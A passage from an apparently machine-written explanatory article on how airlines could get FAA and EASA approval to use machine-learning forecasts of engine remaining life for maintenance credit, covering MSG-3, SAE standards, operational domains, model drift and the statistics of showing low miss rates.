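Manufacturers, airlines and authorities use a method called MSG-3 to decide which maintenance tasks a new aircraft requires. They rate how serious each possible failure is, then choose tasks to prevent its causes. In a recent addition, the Level 3 analysis, they determine whether monitoring can replace all or part of a task. The aircraft manufacturer selects the monitoring function, so an airline can't use this route on its own, even if it has a good model.

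Rajamani names two credited applications by Delta's maintenance division, both on the Boeing 737. One monitors the rear pressure bulkhead and the other the structure around Wi-Fi antennas. Neither forecasts how long an engine will last. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Waller (2025) lists support for visual inspection and for troubleshooting as maintenance uses of machine learning, and these don't forecast engine life either. A 2024 EASA concept paper comes closer, with a case in which the aircraft's usage determines when to inspect for corrosion. These examples suggest that credit for a learned engine forecast is rare, if it exists at all.

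Life limits on disks and similar parts are part of the mandatory airworthiness limitations. If monitoring is used to meet one of these limitations, the FAA automatically rates the function as critical. The FAA has a separate policy on usage-based lifing, which calculates how much of a part's life is gone based on how the airline has actually used it.

An RUL model trained on engine removals can't justify a longer disk life. Airlines retire disks long before they are expected to burst, so removal records contain almost no information about when disks would burst. The evidence for a longer life has to come mainly from material tests and stress calculations. A learned model might help estimate the loads on each flight, but that is a different task from predicting engine removals.

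### What held approval back

Rajamani argues that certification has been a barrier to wider use of health monitoring, partly because monitoring doesn't fit neatly into the approval of an aircraft. Sensors on the engine collect the data, but computers on the ground often analyse them, usually with ordinary commercial hardware and software. The findings that would show whether an alert was right come later, from the workshop that takes the engine apart. Until recently there was little guidance on how to approve all of these parts as one system.

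Rajamani points to three developments that have made approval easier: the new step in MSG-3, the FAA circular and new standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body. He concludes that it is now harder to argue that regulators oppose health monitoring. He chairs SAE's executive standards committee, so he has an interest in presenting the standards as useful. But the documents give applicants a procedure they lacked before.

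Rajamani acknowledges that a procedure doesn't supply the evidence. The applicant must still show that monitoring is as safe as the scheduled maintenance it replaces. Showing this may now be the harder problem for a learned engine forecast.

### How an airline gets FAA authorisation

The holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer, must first get the monitoring system certified for credit and establish how serious a failure of the monitored system would be. The severity rating determines the standards for transmitting, analysing and protecting the data. The FAA expects the ground equipment to be as accurate and reliable as the rest of the monitoring chain, because maintenance decisions depend on it.

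The airline then applies for an authorisation called D302. It must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use monitoring for credit, and its application must cover seven areas. The last column of the table shows how each area applies to an RUL model.

| Area | What the airline provides | For an RUL model |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Proof that the FAA has approved the system for these aircraft, and a procedure for assessing changes | An airline's own model needs a design approval first |
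| Supporting documents | Purpose, analysis methods, minimum performance and treatment of missing data | The model version, its inputs and its tested accuracy |
| Organisation | Who is responsible and who receives alerts | The airline stays responsible even if a contractor runs the model |
| Data retention | Secure records, open to the FAA and accident investigators | The readings and the forecast behind each decision |
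| Training | Staff who know which uses carry credit | Planners who know on which routes a forecast is only advice |
| Airworthiness decisions | A manual that lets an alert trigger maintenance | A fixed limit, such as a lower bound of 150 flights |
| Maintenance programme | An explanation of how monitoring changes the programme | The tasks that the forecast postpones or replaces |

Whatever the model predicts, the FAA doesn't accept monitoring as a substitute for a required inspection item, which is a check of maintenance work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. When data are missing, the airline may have to go back to the ordinary manual task, so it needs to keep the staff and tools for a task it rarely performs.

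The FAA is interested in false alarms as well as missed faults. Airlines with a formal surveillance system should connect the monitoring to it. Airlines without one need a way to report both faults that the monitoring failed to detect and detections that the workshop couldn't confirm.

The circular is not legally binding and describes one acceptable way to comply. It sets no maximum miss rate and has no requirements specific to machine learning. It defines an alert level as a fixed value that represents degradation, which suits a debris sensor better than an RUL forecast. A forecast also depends on an assumption about future flights, so two engines with identical wear can be on different sides of the alert level because one will fly longer routes. An authority would have to approve that assumption along with the alert level.

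### A checklist for engine monitoring

SAE International's standard for engines is ARP5987A, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2024). It covers the whole health management system, including the ground equipment that had lacked guidance. The required integrity depends on what could happen to the aircraft if the monitoring fails.

ARP5987A gives applicants a checklist but doesn't set assurance levels for hardware or software. It also leaves open the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" and lets the applicant and the regulator decide on criticality and mitigation. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both minor and dangerous failures, but it means an airline can complete the checklist without knowing how many correct forecasts it will need for approval.

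A newer standard, ARP7122, covers the whole vehicle and is due to replace ARP5987A, according to Rajamani. The applicant answers nine questions about justifying the monitoring, designing it with protection against failures, and continuing to validate it in service. The standard is partly meant to allow monitoring that has no conventional task behind it, which MSG-3 still doesn't permit.

Older FAA guidance on helicopter monitoring suggested using different kinds of hardware and independently developed software to protect against errors. For an engine forecast, the airline could compare the network's prediction with a simple trend line for exhaust temperature margin. But if both use the same temperature sensor, drift in that sensor would cause errors in both.

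### European rules for learned systems

Ordinary software certification assumes that people write requirements and code that others can trace back to those requirements. A neural network's behaviour instead depends on its training data. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE described this problem in a 2021 publication and have since worked on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for aviation systems with machine learning. As of August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

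EASA published its first proposed AI specifications, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and intends them as a common framework for trustworthy AI across aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people.

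These are still proposals. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It could matter more to airlines, because the project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulation on continuing airworthiness among those to be amended. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was planned for 2026, but at the start of December 2026 it was not among the newest entries on EASA's public consultation list.

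EASA also publishes non-binding concept papers that show applicants what to expect. Issue 2, from March 2024, is more relevant than the proposed Issue 3 to an RUL network that advises a maintenance planner, because it covers machine learning that assists people. Issue 3 was released on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes its main additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate with no person present, none of which is typical of such a network.

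The Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project looked for practical ways to test whether a model generalises, whether its data are complete and representative, and whether it is robust. EASA planned to use the results to specify how applicants could meet its objectives. All three questions apply to an RUL model used on new routes, and generalisation is the hardest to test because the long-route engines have not reached the end of their lives.

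### The operational domain and representative data

The operational domain is the set of conditions for which the applicant declares that the system works. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper presented to Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that the system performs safely and reliably within this domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes an operational design domain for the learned component. This domain also guides how the training data are selected, collected and prepared.

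The domain for an engine forecast should include flight length, thrust rating, dust exposure and the version of the turbine parts, as well as limits on altitude, speed and air temperature. A six-hour flight can stay within the same altitude, speed and temperature limits as a short one and still cause more wear because its cruise lasts longer. The domain should also include combinations of these conditions, because a model trained on short flights in dusty places and long flights in clean ones has no training data on long flights in dust.

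Representative data have to cover this domain in suitable proportions. Suppose 1 percent of each engine's flights in the training data lasted six hours. The data would cover six-hour flights, but no engine would have worn out mainly on them. The model could learn what sensors read during a long flight without learning how long an engine lasts when most of its flights are long.

Forecasts can be poor even for engines that make up a large share of the data, as with the overconfident forecasts for long-haul engines in the N-CMAPSS benchmark. An airline should therefore report accuracy for each part of the domain as well as the fleet average.

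EASA would not necessarily require a tool to be qualified (formally shown to be reliable) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants qualification that matches the risk.

Predictions of remaining life are much better suited to advice than to credit, which would let an airline skip some required inspections. When a model recommends removing an engine now, mechanics can check whether the engine is worn. When the model predicts another 1,500 flights, an inspection can confirm the engine's present condition but not that it will last that long. An airline relies on that prediction for safety only if it skips required inspections, and it can't verify the prediction independently before acting on it.

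### Moving the short-haul model to long routes

The airline with six-hour routes must first redefine what the model predicts, since lost exhaust temperature margin may no longer be the reason its engines are removed. It must also state which future routes each forecast assumes.

The alert limit also changes with how often an engine flies. On a short route with 2,000 flights a year, a warning 150 flights ahead gives the workshop about four weeks. On a long route with 500 flights a year, the same warning gives almost four months, and four weeks' notice would take only 38 flights. If the workshop needs four weeks on both routes, keeping the limit at 150 flights would cause the airline to remove long-route engines too early.

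The new routes can also change the legal status of the monitoring. US rules require engine condition monitoring for twin-engine airliners on extended operations, which take them far from a suitable airport. If the airline's six-hour routes cross an ocean and it uses the model to meet this requirement, the FAA rates the function as critical by default. SAE International notes a precedent for using ground-based monitoring in this role, but the airline could no longer treat the model as optional advice.

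Retesting should use data from the complete lives of long-route engines that were not used in training or adaptation. Until those data exist, the airline can test only parts of the forecast. It can check whether the model assigns almost no wear to new engines on long flights, and compare predicted wear with what mechanics find when an engine goes to the workshop. EASA also asks whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, which here would include a failed sensor, a recent overhaul or an engine that spent half its life on short routes.

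After the model enters service, the airline has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's accuracy. Out-of-range detectors can identify unfamiliar flight conditions, but they can't show whether forecasts have become less accurate.

One simple check of an RUL forecast doesn't require data from engines that have reached the end of their lives. If an engine keeps flying the same kind of route, a correct forecast should fall by about one flight for each flight flown. For the invented engine, the corrected short-route model predicts 100 remaining flights at first and 80 after ten long flights. The forecast falls twice as fast as it should, so the check can reveal the wrong wear rate while the engine still has 80 percent of its life left.

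Noise in real wear estimates limits this check. In the earlier example with 5 percent errors, measuring a doubled wear rate took about 900 flights. A model that subtracts an engine's age from a typical lifetime would also always pass, because its forecast falls by exactly one per flight even if the lifetime is wrong. The airline still has to compare forecasts with actual engine removals as they become available.

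### When adapting the model is a change

Whether an airline needs FAA authorisation to adapt the model depends mainly on how it uses the forecast. If the forecast is only advice and has no influence on airworthiness, the airline can adapt the model without authorisation. It should still record which version produced each forecast, because otherwise it can't tell later whether the adaptation helped.

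For maintenance credit, the FAA requires a procedure for analysing changes to the monitored fleet that may affect the authorisation. The circular doesn't mention retraining, but the authorisation is based on documents that describe the analysis methods and their minimum performance, and a retrained network may no longer match them. Such a change would therefore probably need assessment. Whether it needs a new approval would depend on the design approval and the severity of the failures involved.

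A small software update can require as much retesting as a new network, because the number of altered weights is a poor guide to the importance of a change. For example, adaptive batch normalisation changes very little in a network, yet it can make healthy engines in a young fleet look worn out.

If a network is approved for flights of one to two hours, six-hour flights are outside its operational domain. The evidence for the approval doesn't apply to them, even if the network hasn't changed.

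Some methods would adapt continuously as new readings arrive, so the model in use would soon differ from the one the airline tested. To avoid this, the airline can keep the approved version fixed while running an adapted version in the background for several months. It can then compare the two versions' forecasts and switch only after an assessment. However, the approved version may become outdated while the airline collects evidence for the next one.

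### Why 299 failures are needed

Suppose an authority wants 95 percent confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of failures. The airline must first define a miss, for example as an engine that reaches the end of its life without the agreed warning. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 percent, the probability of catching $n$ independent failures in a row would be $0.99^n$. The airline therefore needs

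$$0.99^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

So it takes 299 failures without a miss. If the model misses one, the airline needs 473 failures in total.

Good models can easily fail this test. A model that misses 0.5 percent of failures has half the allowed miss rate, but its chance of catching 299 failures in a row is 22 percent. For a reasonable chance of passing, an applicant needs either a much better model or a larger test that allows some misses.

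The failures also have to be independent. If they come in groups of ten with a shared cause, and the model catches or misses each group as a whole, 299 failures provide only about as much information as 30. With 30 successes, the airline could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below 9.5 percent. Perfect warnings on all 18 compressors in the study of aircraft in service would have supported a limit on the miss rate of about 15 percent at the same confidence.

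Complete engine lives are scarce. If the airline has 50 engines on long routes and each lasts nine years, five or six reach the end of their lives each year, and collecting the 299 needed for the test would take about 54 years. Twenty such airlines could do it in less than three years by pooling their records, and the FAA encourages operators to share monitoring data with the manufacturer. But the pooled records would have to come from similar routes and engine hardware, or the test would no longer be specific to engines like the airline's.

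Engines that the airline removes after a warning provide only part of the evidence. Rajamani calls workshop findings the most direct way to validate monitoring. They can show whether the engine had the predicted damage, but not how many flights it had left.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A model that issued a warning for every engine on every flight would never miss a failure and would pass the test, but it would be useless, so the airline has to set a separate limit on unnecessary removals.

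The 1 percent target is only an example. A fairer target might be the miss rate of the inspection that the model replaces, although that rate may be uncertain. If the inspection misses 5 percent of failures, 59 failures without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, 1 percent may be far too high, and a target of 0.1 percent would require 2,995 failures without a miss.

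### Staged approval with inspections kept

Since no airline can collect this evidence before using a model, one proposal is to approve the model in stages. The airline first uses the forecasts as advice and keeps every inspection. If the model does well, the authority lets the airline inspect less often, as with the magnetic plugs, and removes the inspection only after much more experience.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this helps. Suppose a fault becomes visible to inspectors 300 flight hours before it causes a failure, and any inspection in that period finds it. Inspections every 500 hours then have a 60 percent chance of finding the fault in time, and the model has to catch only the faults they miss. The table shows how well the model must perform if inspections and the model together may miss no more than 1 percent of all faults.

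| Inspection interval (hours) | Faults found by inspection | Highest acceptable miss rate of the model | Failures without a miss needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | any | 0 |
| 400 | 75% | 4% | 74 |
| 500 | 60% | 2.5% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.4% | 209 |
| No inspections | 0% | 1% | 299 |

The airline can therefore start with little evidence and extend the interval as evidence accumulates. The inspections it keeps also test the model, since they can reveal damage the model missed. This approach fits existing rules, because MSG-3 allows monitoring to be combined with inspection. It also fits EASA's aim, reported by AIN, of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

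The objection is that the evidence accumulates too slowly for the later stages. Approving even a 400-hour interval would require 74 failures, which would take the airline with 50 engines about 13 years to accumulate. Longer intervals also give the airline fewer chances to find the model's mistakes, even though it is relying on the model more. An engine that flies 3,000 hours a year gets 30 inspections at 100-hour intervals but only six at 500-hour intervals.

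A long record without accidents can also be misleading, because a fleet with a poor model stays safe if inspections catch every fault the model misses. The authority should therefore count all the faults the model misses, including those that inspections catch. Staff may also start to trust the forecasts too much and inspect less carefully, a risk that EASA recognises for AI systems in general.

A change of route weakens the case further because evidence from short flights may not apply to long ones. The airline should therefore return to the original inspection interval when it moves engines to a new route, even if the model has performed well for years. It may be able to extend the interval faster the second time if the engine parts and the type of damage are the same. But the new wear rate could shorten the 300 hours on which the table depends. If it fell to 100 hours, inspections every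 500 hours would find 20 percent of the faults instead of 60 percent.

Staged approval is therefore most convincing for damage that develops slowly and is visible to inspectors, such as eroded compressor blades. It offers little protection against cracks that inspectors can't see or that grow to failure between inspections. For those failures, the model would have to meet the full target from the first day, or the airline would have to keep the fixed life limit.
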